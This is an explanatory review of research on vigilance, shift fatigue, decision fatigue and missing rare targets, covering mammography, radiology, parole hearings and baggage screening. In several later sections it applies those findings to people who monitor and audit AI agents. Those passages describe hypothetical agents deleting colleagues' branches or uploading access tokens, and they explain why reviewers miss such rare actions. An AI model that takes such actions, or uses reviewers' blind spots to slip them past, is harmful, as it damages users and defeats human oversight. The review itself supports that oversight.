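Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, tested for the vigilance decrement in ordinary clinical work, using records of 1,069,566 women from a trial at 46 English screening centres. Two experts examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. The experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks.

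The trial was designed to counter the vigilance decrement. According to its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, readers usually go through 30 to 50 women's mammograms in a batch. If both readers work in the same order and become less vigilant towards the end, they will be most likely to miss cancers in the same women. The trial therefore had the second reader go through some batches in reverse order. This made no difference to how many cancers the readers found.

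For the later analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted how many women each expert had assessed since their last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. Cancer detection did not change significantly over 200 women, which takes most experts about two hours or more, but the share of women recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

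Recalls and reading times fell in the same way when the expert worked through the batch backwards, so the decline wasn't due to the women at the end being easier to assess. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, so it didn't come from faster experts choosing longer sessions either.

In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and found a small drop in detections. They counted any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break.

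| | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | No significant change over 200 women | 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the 10th woman, 3.6 at the 200th |
| Objections | 4.66% of women recalled at the start, 3.24% at the 200th | 5.4% false alarms at the 10th woman, 3.9% at the 200th |
| Reading time | Mean of 73.7 seconds at the start, 55.1 at the 200th | Median of 35 seconds at the 10th woman, 23 at the 150th |

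The Norwegian data leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. Colleagues also sometimes gave radiologists suspicious cases to read early, which probably explains why the first three women in a batch were about twice as likely to have a cancer detected as women after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues excluded those three positions from their main analysis, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that radiologists also set difficult cases aside for later. The English trial's software recorded such changes of order, so the researchers could exclude those cases.

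The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The English estimate is that the odds of finding a cancer fall by 0.2% with every five women, with a margin of error from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The Norwegian loss of about 10% is well inside that range, so the English study rules out only a much larger loss.

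The two results look even more alike in terms of signal detection theory. The Norwegian radiologists' catch rate fell from 88.6% at the 10th woman to 84.8% at the 200th, while their false alarm rate fell from 5.2% to 3.8% of women without a detected cancer. Their d′, which measures how well they told cancers from harmless images, was therefore about 2.8 at both points. Their criterion, c, rose from 0.21 to 0.37, which means they became less willing to flag an image. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that the criterion became stricter without a corresponding change in d′.

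If English readers became more reluctant to recall women, they should have missed a few more cancers. Suppose a reader starts by catching 80% of cancers and wrongly recalling 4% of women without cancer. If d′ stays the same while false alarms fall to 2.5%, the reader should catch about 74% of cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the English readers began by recalling so many women that becoming stricter mostly meant no longer recalling those with minimal signs of disease. They may be right, but their figures are also consistent with a small drop in detections.

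Breaks partly reversed the fall in recall rate. After at least eight hours away from reading, experts recalled 5% of women at first. After a break of 20 minutes or more, they started at 4.7%, even though their rate had often been much lower at the end of the previous session. Broadbent suspected in 1961 that people recover after a rest because their criterion relaxes again, and the English data fit that idea. These experts raised more false alarms after a break, but their cancer detection did not clearly improve.

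### Why the clock and the mammograms differ

A mammogram reader can take as long as they like over an image, whereas Mackworth's participants had to keep up with the pointer. **Self-pacing** probably helps, but it doesn't always prevent a decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of their images. The study found little sign of a decline when the workload was low or moderate, but it did find one when the workload was high. Self-pacing also lets people speed up, though Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in cancers found.

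**Images that stay in view**, such as mammograms, let a reader whose mind has wandered look again, which isn't possible with a double jump. In 1971, Broadbent reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals remain visible. Teichner's comparison of 37 studies found smaller declines for still signals than for moving or changing ones, but it supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because many of the still signals were brief flashes that also disappeared.

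Expertise is a less convincing explanation. The English readers had to assess at least 5,000 women a year, and people with that much practice can often sense something abnormal in an image within a quarter of a second. In Fisk and Schneider's laboratory study, performance stayed stable once several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic. But the wartime radar operators were extensively trained, and their detection still declined. The Norwegian radiologists were also experts, and they found slightly fewer cancers as they went on.

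**Real stakes** may not prevent the decrement either. People in experiments know that nobody will die if they miss a double jump, so they may not try as hard as someone looking for cancer. But the wartime radar operators were looking for submarines, and their detection still declined. A study of 16 radar operators who received simulated signals mixed into live air traffic, however, found no decrement. The wartime report gave few details of its methods and didn't state how many operators took part, so neither study settles the matter.

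Self-pacing and images that stay in view are therefore the better explanations, but mammogram readers have both, and no study has varied them separately among experts at work. The criterion became stricter in the clinics much as it did in the laboratory, so that change needs no such explanation, although its effect on missed signals differed between the two settings.

### Watching agents and auditing their work

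None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying their results to reviewers is an inference. Live monitoring looks more like the clock task, because the agent sets the pace, nearly everything it does is acceptable, and the chance to stop a command soon passes.

Reviewing an agent's work only partly resembles Mackworth's task. His participants knew exactly what a double jump looked like, but a dangerous command can take many forms and may look ordinary to someone who doesn't know the project. An agent's log is also more varied than a moving pointer, which might keep a reviewer interested or tire them faster.

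*From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) compared the driving tasks in published experiments with 18 features of classic vigilance tasks. The driving tasks shared only 36% of the features on average, even though driving seems an obvious case of vigilance. Researchers had often not reported enough detail to judge the rest. This is a reason not to treat Mackworth's 10 percent, or his half-hour, as a forecast for people who watch agents.

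Lapses in attention may matter most, since the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents in real time. Telling such reviewers to object more readily won't help with commands they never see. Delaying a risky command by a minute might help, because a reviewer who had looked away could still catch it, although the agent would have to wait.

Memory could also be a problem, because a reviewer has to judge each command against what the user authorised, perhaps an hour earlier. If Parasuraman was right about remembered standards, keeping the user's instructions next to the log should help when the agent works quickly. This would be easy to try, though See and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't completely prevent the decline in detection.

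Audits are more like mammography, because the work stays in view and the reviewer decides how long to spend on it. Over a series of audits, a reviewer may read faster and object less, with little or no loss in the faults they catch. But mammogram readers look for one disease in standard images and spend a median of 36 seconds on each woman. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers who caught a silent fault took almost 11 minutes, including repairs. In two hours, a reviewer could get through about 200 women's mammograms but only 11 such tasks, and nobody knows whether a reviewer's criterion shifts with the number of cases or with the time spent.

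A team could use planted cases to check both live monitoring and audits. In live monitoring, some cases should appear in the first ten minutes and others after half an hour, because comparing the first hour with the second would miss most of the decline found in laboratory studies. For audits, the team could follow the English trial and give two reviewers the same work in opposite orders, so that the difficulty of the work can't explain a difference between early and late audits. In both cases, the team would need to count false alarms as well as catches.

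## Long shifts, breaks and rotation

Radiologists make serious errors more often late in long shifts, especially after about ten hours, and often make more of them at night. The cause is hard to identify because several things change together over a working day. People have been awake longer and handled more cases, the time of day is different, and they may be keen to go home.

The evidence is much weaker for "decision fatigue", the popular idea that making decisions makes later ones worse. Studies of people at work also give little support for compulsory breaks every 10 to 30 minutes, though some screening jobs require them.

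### Errors late in radiology shifts

Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, studied a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Second readings and internal checks revealed 4,294 major errors in 2,922,377 examinations, or 0.15%. The errors came nine hours into the shift on average, with a median of ten hours and a peak between ten and twelve. If errors fell evenly across a 12-hour shift, the median would be six hours.

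The timing of errors doesn't give an error rate for each hour, because radiologists may also have read more examinations late in their shifts. The workload comparison is even less informative. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts, but a shift with more examinations has more chances to contain an error. The number of examinations per shift varied so widely that shifts with an error would average about 120 even if every examination carried the same risk.

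Ruutiainen and colleagues (2013), in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, compared error rates across the shift. Residents, who are doctors training as specialists, wrote 8,062 reports during 12-hour overnight shifts at one American hospital. Senior radiologists then reviewed every report and counted a major error if their correction could have affected the patient's care. The error rate was about 1% in the first ten hours and 2% in the last two. The published percentages imply the following counts:

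| Hours into the shift | Reports | Major errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 560 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,223 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,798 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6 to 8 | 1,583 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 8 to 10 | 1,610 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 10 to 12 | 1,185 | 23 | 1.9% |

(The percentages leave three of the 79 errors unassigned.) The last two hours therefore had about 11 extra errors per 1,000 reports. After Ruutiainen and colleagues adjusted for scan type and other differences, the odds of an error were 1.94 times as high in those two hours, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.21. The number of examinations in the shift made no clear difference.

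The error rate barely changed for ten hours and then jumped, whereas steadily growing tiredness should produce a gradual rise. With about 12 errors in most blocks, though, a gradual rise would be easy to miss. Residents may also have hurried to finish, and the last two hours of these shifts always came towards morning, when the body clock makes people less alert. Ruutiainen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of the body clock.

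These error rates don't give catch rates either. If the error rate doubles, the catch rate could fall a little or a lot, depending on how many scans contained something to find.

Errors may also build up over a working week, but the evidence is mixed. Hanna and colleagues found a slight increase in errors over consecutive working days that could be due to chance. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* reports that Vosshenrich and colleagues compared residents' draft reports with the final versions and found that the two became less similar over both the day and the week. A larger difference doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis was wrong, since seniors also correct wording.

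### Accuracy before and after a day's work

Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give people similar cases when they are fresh and when they are tired. In one of several tests described in *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019), 40 radiologists and residents looked for bone fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal case more suspicious than a random normal one, so it doesn't depend on how readily they report a fracture.

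In the simplest version of signal detection theory, this means d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. A reader with a neutral criterion would catch 77% of fractures instead of 80%. A full day's work therefore seems to make people slightly worse at telling good from bad, whereas mammogram readers mostly became less willing to flag a scan as a session went on.

Results from other tests were less consistent. When 44 readers looked for lumps in chest scans, residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% over the day, but experienced radiologists' accuracy didn't fall. In a third test, 20 radiologists who had already worked eight hours found major fractures as well as 20 rested radiologists did. Experience may offer some protection, but experienced readers' results weren't reported separately in the first test, and none of these tests directly compared individual readers' tiredness with their performance.

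Night work had a larger effect. Twelve radiologists scored 0.926 on bone X-rays during the day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift. By then they had been working, had missed a night's sleep and were reading at a different time of day, so even this test can't show which factor mattered most.

### Night work and the pace of cases

In ordinary hospital work, the night effect is usually smaller. Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, compared day and night assignments among 32 radiologists in specialist training. The radiologists made clinically important errors in 2.0% of scans by day and 3.0% by night. The rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of a night assignment to 3.7% in the second, so time into the shift seems to matter as well as the time of day. Ten of the 32 didn't have a higher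 error rate at night.

A large relative increase can still be small in absolute terms. A 2025 review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, gives major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight, an increase of about 50% but only eight more errors in every 10,000 examinations. The review also cites an analysis of several industries that found a 30% higher risk of accidents and injuries on night shifts.

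Some hospitals found no night effect. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), seniors corrected slightly fewer of the juniors' reports at night than by day, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors read about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. Their hospital also gave them 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Either the slower pace or the rest could explain the result, but the juniors always had both, so their effects can't be separated.

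Pace seems to matter. In *Effect of Work Hours, Caseload, Shift Type, and Experience*, Davenport and colleagues (2010) found that residents made more errors when they read more cases per hour. The odds of an error were 1.6 times as high on weekend day shifts as on overnight shifts, so a busy day shift can be more error-prone than a night shift. These comparisons didn't adjust for other differences between the shifts.

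Later research on brain and spine scans had similar results. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* found a higher error rate on shifts with more scans. It measured errors per 1,000 scans, which avoids the problem with Hanna's workload comparison. The trade magazine ITN (2023) reported another analysis in which the odds of an error rose with the number of scans in a shift (odds ratio 1.27) and with the time spent on a scan (1.18). Radiologists probably take longer over difficult scans, so the second result doesn't mean that reading slowly causes errors. The link between errors and the number of scans held on weekdays but not at weekends.

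### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions takes mental effort, and that people who have made many of them start to choose whatever is easiest. If this is right, a reviewer's hundredth decision would be worse than their first even in the middle of the morning, before a long day has tired them.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who each heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after each break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges tend to refuse requests because refusal leaves the prisoner's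 situation unchanged.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, who said that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found that scheduling alone could make approvals fall before a break. Granting a request took the judges 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the cases heard then will mostly be short ones, which tend to be refusals, and the postponed long case will open the next session. Glöckner simulated a judge who worked this way but never tired and heard cases in random order. The simulated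 approvals fell about as steeply as the real ones.

The simulation assumes that the judge can guess roughly how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that assumption, the drop shrank to about 15%, and the remaining drop appeared only because the analysis, like Danziger's, left out the last 5% of cases in each session.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system, this time keeping the last cases in each session. Approvals fell from about 60% to about 30%, roughly half the original drop. The decline didn't depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and the researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so an independent team's analysis would be stronger evidence.

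Some effect of case order is therefore plausible, but its cause is unknown. The judges may have been hungry or in a worse mood, and Meier and colleagues don't claim to know which. They also mention a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed. A falling approval rate also doesn't show that the later rulings were worse, because nobody knows which requests the judges should have granted.

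Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test for *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. A journal accepted their method before they had access to the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most interesting result.

The test compared nurses in the early afternoon, when those finishing a morning shift worked alongside those who had just arrived. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the new arrivals had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue, so neither the time of day nor the type of caller could explain a difference between them.

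Decision fatigue should have made the morning nurses rate calls as more urgent, the safe choice, and rely more on the rating they usually gave for that complaint. Across 9,648 calls, neither change was large enough to matter. The odds of giving the usual rating were 1.07 times as high (margin of error 0.94 to 1.20), and urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Nurses also gave similar ratings just before and just after a break.

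Andersson and colleagues calculate that their data were at least 22 times more likely if decision fatigue had no effect than if it had one. That figure overstates the evidence because the calculation allowed for effects of ten points or more on a five-point scale, and almost any real effect would seem like none compared with effects that large. The narrow margins of error are better evidence. They rule out a large effect on ratings over six hours but not a small one, and they don't show whether the ratings were correct.

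The morning nurses did finish their calls faster, by perhaps 17 seconds. They might have wanted to get home. But the pattern isn't consistent, because calls just before a break were slightly longer than calls just after one.

The same data show how easily researchers can mistake something else for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about 8 a.m. and 21.1% at about midnight. A researcher who considered only the time of day could conclude that tired nurses are more cautious, but people who call at midnight may be sicker. Many earlier studies relied on time of day or the order of appointments to infer fatigue.

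*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) describes an analysis of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many forecasts. Analysts may have had less time for each forecast on those days, so the result could be due to workload rather than the number of decisions they had already made.

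### Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation

Rules require people who examine cervical cell samples for signs of cancer to take a break every 10 to 15 minutes, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. Airport baggage screeners must take one every 20 to 30 minutes. Both rules are meant to prevent the decline in detection that psychologists found in the laboratory.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that tested the rule. One group of X-ray screeners kept to their usual 20-minute sessions, while the other could work for up to 60 minutes and decide when to stop. Both groups looked for simulated weapons and other threats that the airport had added to the images, and the researchers found no difference in the percentage each group caught.

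This suggests that experienced screeners can judge when they need a break. It doesn't show that an hour of compulsory watching is safe, because people in the second group could stop when they felt their attention slipping. The English mammogram readers also chose their own breaks, and their cancer detection didn't clearly fall over the course of 200 women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast screening should let experts work without interruption for as long as they choose. That is reasonable when the material stays on the screen, but Mackworth's participants watched for signals that vanished at once, and they benefited from a half-hour break.

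The best evidence for **shorter shifts** comes from a hospital that cut residents' weekday night shifts from 12 hours to 10. In *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011) found that the share of reports with major errors fell from 1.0% to 0.5%, and that these errors no longer peaked in the last two hours of the shift.

The two missing hours alone cannot explain such a large fall. Based on Ruutiainen's figures from the same six months of 12-hour shifts, dropping the last two hours would lower the overall rate only to about 0.8%. Residents may have worked more carefully throughout a shorter night, but there was no comparison group, and the residents or their cases may have changed between the two halves of the year. The calculation should also include errors made by whoever read the scans that arrived in the two hours the residents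 no longer covered.

For CT scans, a smaller peak remained in the last two hours of the shorter shift, at 1.7% compared with 1.1% overall. If that peak is real, part of the problem may come from nearing the end of a shift, however long the shift is. Shortening shifts wouldn't remove that part, but giving the last few cases a second reading might.

Organizations can also move difficult work to better hours. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, recommend keeping advanced scans for daytime where possible. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest putting safety-critical tasks near the start of a shift, but they note that researchers have yet to properly test most remedies, including the timing of breaks, in real workplaces.

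The evidence for **rotation between tasks** is even weaker. In Helton and Russell's experiment, a short rest protected students' sensitivity but a switch to another visual task didn't. The experiment lasted under five minutes, so it is weak evidence about rotating jobs over a day, but it gives a reason to doubt that moving from one monitoring screen to another counts as a rest.

### Reviewing agents for a full shift

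These findings come from other jobs, but they give a team good reason to avoid reviews after the tenth hour of work and some reason to avoid them at night. They don't support a rule that reviewers must stop after a fixed number of decisions.

Night work is often easier to avoid with agents than in a hospital, because an approval request, unlike an emergency scan, can wait until morning while the agent works on something else or stops. A team could let agents continue with safe, reversible work overnight and hold production changes and payments for the day shift. Reviewers would need enough time for the morning queue, since rushing could bring back the errors that the delay was meant to prevent. Shortening shifts without reducing the number of requests might achieve little, because reviewers would also have to work faster.

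Reviewers doing audits should probably choose their own breaks, as the mammogram readers did. During live monitoring, an agent keeps acting while its reviewer rests, so the team would have to pause the agent or have a second person take over. A reviewer who knows that nobody can relieve them may put off a break they need.

Andersson's method would also work for agent oversight. A team could overlap two shifts for an hour or two, randomly assign requests to reviewers who are finishing and reviewers who have just started, and give both groups the same planted cases. Comparing the groups' catch rates and false alarm rates would separate the effect of hours worked from that of time of day, which most of the radiology studies couldn't do.

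Such a test could detect only a large effect. By the usual statistical conventions, reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 planted cases in each group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, like the one implied by the fracture test, would take nearly 3,000 in each group. Most teams will never plant that many, so they will have to decide on shift lengths without knowing whether their own reviewers get slightly worse by the evening.

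## Why rare dangerous actions are missed

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested and have just started. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in imitation X-rays of baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

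Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added known cancers to the ordinary work of mammogram readers, where cancer is rare, and the readers missed 30% of them. When cancers were common, readers missed only 12% of the same cases, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since people may read differently in a test than in a clinic.

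How often each kind of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items. A reviewer of AI agents has the same problem, because even if 1% of actions are dangerous, a particular kind, such as deleting a colleague's branches, may account for a tiny fraction of that 1%.

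### Giving up early and wanting more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that when targets are rare, people who haven't found anything stop searching sooner, and people who have found something suspicious want more evidence before they report it. The second effect is a higher criterion, c, with no change in d′.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, used eye tracking to study why people miss rare targets. They had 32 students search displays of 24 letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 18% of the targets, and looked at another 14% without reporting them.

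People who search for longer tend to do better. Peltier and Becker (2017) tested 141 students for *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* and found that the time students took to decide that a display had no target correlated strongly with their accuracy (0.79). But forcing people to wait before they answer hasn't eliminated the low-prevalence effect, perhaps because people can wait without searching.

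The evidence for a stricter criterion is stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of displays to one with targets in about half. The criterion was much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations (margin of error 1.5 to 2.1), and sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices showed similar shifts.

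The true average shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Some of the shift may come from people giving up early, since c also appears to rise when people skip items.

Reviewers of AI agents may miss a rare dangerous action because they need more evidence before flagging anything, or because they stop searching too early. The balance probably depends on the task. An approval request for a one-line command leaves little to search, so the first problem is more likely. In an audit of 2,000 changed lines, a reviewer could also stop reading before reaching the bad one.

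### When missing is a rational choice

A reviewer who rarely objects may be responding sensibly to the costs. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the expected cost of errors as low as possible. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, then

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

ln β = d′c

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the action is dangerous than if it is safe before the reviewer should object. When safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1 and both errors are equally bad, β is 99. If the evidence falls short of that, the action is still more likely to be safe. The second line converts β into a position on the reviewer's scale of suspicion, assuming the two equal bell curves described earlier.

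For a reviewer with d′ = 2 and dangerous actions at 1%, equal costs give β = 99. Its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so c is about 2.3. The table shows what happens to 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, as misses become more costly:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best c | Catch rate | Safe actions stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.3 | 10% | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 times | 1.15 | 44% | 16 |
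| 99 times | 0 | 84% | 157 |
| 1,000 times | −1.16 | 98% | 556 |

If missing a dangerous action is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the best possible reviewer catches one dangerous action in ten. That reviewer makes about 9.5 errors per 1,000 actions, compared with 10 for someone who approves everything, and the difference is too small to justify the time spent reading.

A reviewer's decisions depend on the losses the reviewer personally bears. Suppose a needless refusal takes a developer one minute, and restoring deleted branches takes the team 99 minutes, including 10 of the developer's. The team would lose the least time if the developer caught 84% of dangerous actions, but the developer would personally lose the least by catching 44%. Telling the developer to concentrate doesn't change that incentive. Cutting the time a refusal takes from a minute to six seconds would, but there would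 be about ten times as many false alarms, and the agent would have to stop for each one.

Better evidence helps reviewers catch more dangerous actions, even if misses and false alarms are treated as equally bad. If a clearer approval request raised d′ from 2 to 3, a reviewer using the best threshold would catch 49% of dangerous actions instead of 10%, with only about one false alarm per 1,000 actions.

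People don't follow the formula exactly. If Wolfe's participants had raised false alarms on 7% of images when tools were common, and misses and false alarms were equally harmful, the formula would have justified missing about 53% of tools when they were rare. Participants missed 30%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe suggest that the low-prevalence effect is probably adaptive in most situations but may be less so in medical screening, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. The same applies to overseeing an agent with access to a production database, where missing a dangerous action can do far more harm than stopping a safe one.

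### Planting known cases

Since rarity causes the problem, researchers have tried making targets seem more common. According to Peltier and Becker, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect in 2007, and only the one that used bursts of frequent targets raised detection.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra images interrupted the search, and in these, half the images contained a target and participants got feedback. With the bursts, participants missed no more targets in the ordinary images than when targets were common. But they raised more false alarms, had 40% more images to search, and were about as good as before at telling targets from non-targets (measured by d′). In later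 studies of cervical-cell screeners and newly trained baggage screeners, bursts also improved d′. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so one burst in the morning wouldn't help for the whole day.

Becker and colleagues scattered planted cases through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some students also got 50 planted displays, all containing a T, spread through the task, while others got a single burst of 50, half with a T. The students saw the correct answer after each planted display. Both methods improved detection by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

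Two of the later experiments give a sense of the size of the benefit:

| Experiment | Participants | Targets found without planted cases | Targets found with planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With eye tracking | 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| With or without feedback on planted cases | 81 | 68.7% | 74.4% |

False alarms didn't measurably increase in either experiment, but people seldom mistake another letter for a T. Planted cases might cause more false alarms in work where safe and dangerous items look alike.

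The benefit was also narrow. When 160 students searched for both a T and an O, planting only one didn't help them find the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because students began by looking at letters that resembled the target they had seen planted most often, but didn't look at more letters overall. A team that plants only commands that delete branches might therefore train its reviewers to notice deletions and still miss an agent uploading an access token. Reviewers might generalise better from the meaning of commands than students did from the shapes of letters, but these experiments can't show that.

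Even without feedback, students improved on the target that made up 80% of planted cases. They improved on the other target only when they got feedback, and then only a little.

The number of planted cases needed is a practical obstacle. In the first experiment, adding 50 planted targets to the displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. A team whose agents take 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, would need to plant 320 cases to reach 25%. Planting fewer might help, but the experiments didn't test such low shares.

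Airports already plant fake threats with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. Screeners with low scores also have to take extra training, which may explain part of the difference.

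### Planted cases compared with a second reader

Chen and Howe asked whether planted cases could replace double reading, in which two people examine every mammogram. A breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia, uses double reading and calls in a third reader if the first two disagree. Using one reader per mammogram would free half the readers' time, which they could spend on planted cases.

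The researchers tested this on students, using simulated images, 4% of which contained a target. Under double reading, two students searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other arrangement, one student searched each image, and the researchers added enough images with planted targets to raise the share containing a target to 44%. The students knew about the planted images, as radiologists would have to, because a clinic couldn't deceive them. Other students then checked their answers.

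When the target was a letter, planted cases probably improved detection, but false alarms may have risen too. With planted cases, students also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, so the two methods involved the same number of images but not the same amount of time.

With blurred discs that imitated tumours, students again probably found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and the students got no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Only 13 or 14 students did the initial searches, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but it suggests that planted cases are riskier where good and bad items are easy to confuse.

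Adding a second reviewer doesn't reliably prevent misses either. Wolfe's team found that having two people work together did little to reduce misses, while a later experiment by Kunar's team with mammograms found a clear reduction. The benefit depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of dangerous actions will together catch 91% if their misses are independent, but still only 70% if they miss the same actions.

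*Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random but missed some faint ones consistently. A second reviewer should therefore help most when the danger is easy to see. If neither reviewer can see who owns a branch, both are likely to approve deleting it.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly stop 5% of safe actions, and either can stop an action alone, together they will stop nearly 10%. A third person who settles disagreements can reduce the number of safe actions stopped, but may also overrule a correct objection.

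### Feedback, motivation and rewards

Telling people after every decision whether they were right can make the low-prevalence effect worse. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more in studies that gave feedback after every item than in studies that gave none. The margin of error was wide, from 0.1 to 1.9.

People probably miss rare targets because feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of what counts as a target when targets become rare, as Levari and colleagues found when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Studies of searches for rare targets haven't reliably shown this widening.

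People who review agents' actions get similar feedback, even if nobody designed it. Most approvals cause no harm, and most refusals prove unnecessary. Feedback at the end of a block of work may be less harmful, but Caruso's evidence for this comes from a single publication.

Kunar and colleagues gave 60 people without medical training 500 mammograms, 4% of them with a cancer added. After each block, some participants read that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%, regardless of their real score. People who got this false feedback then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell mammograms with cancer from those without, didn't change.

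In a second experiment, participants read that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. They then raised more false alarms but did not clearly miss less, which is worse than not intervening. Deceiving reviewers about their scores would also be hard to sustain, because they would soon stop trusting real scores.

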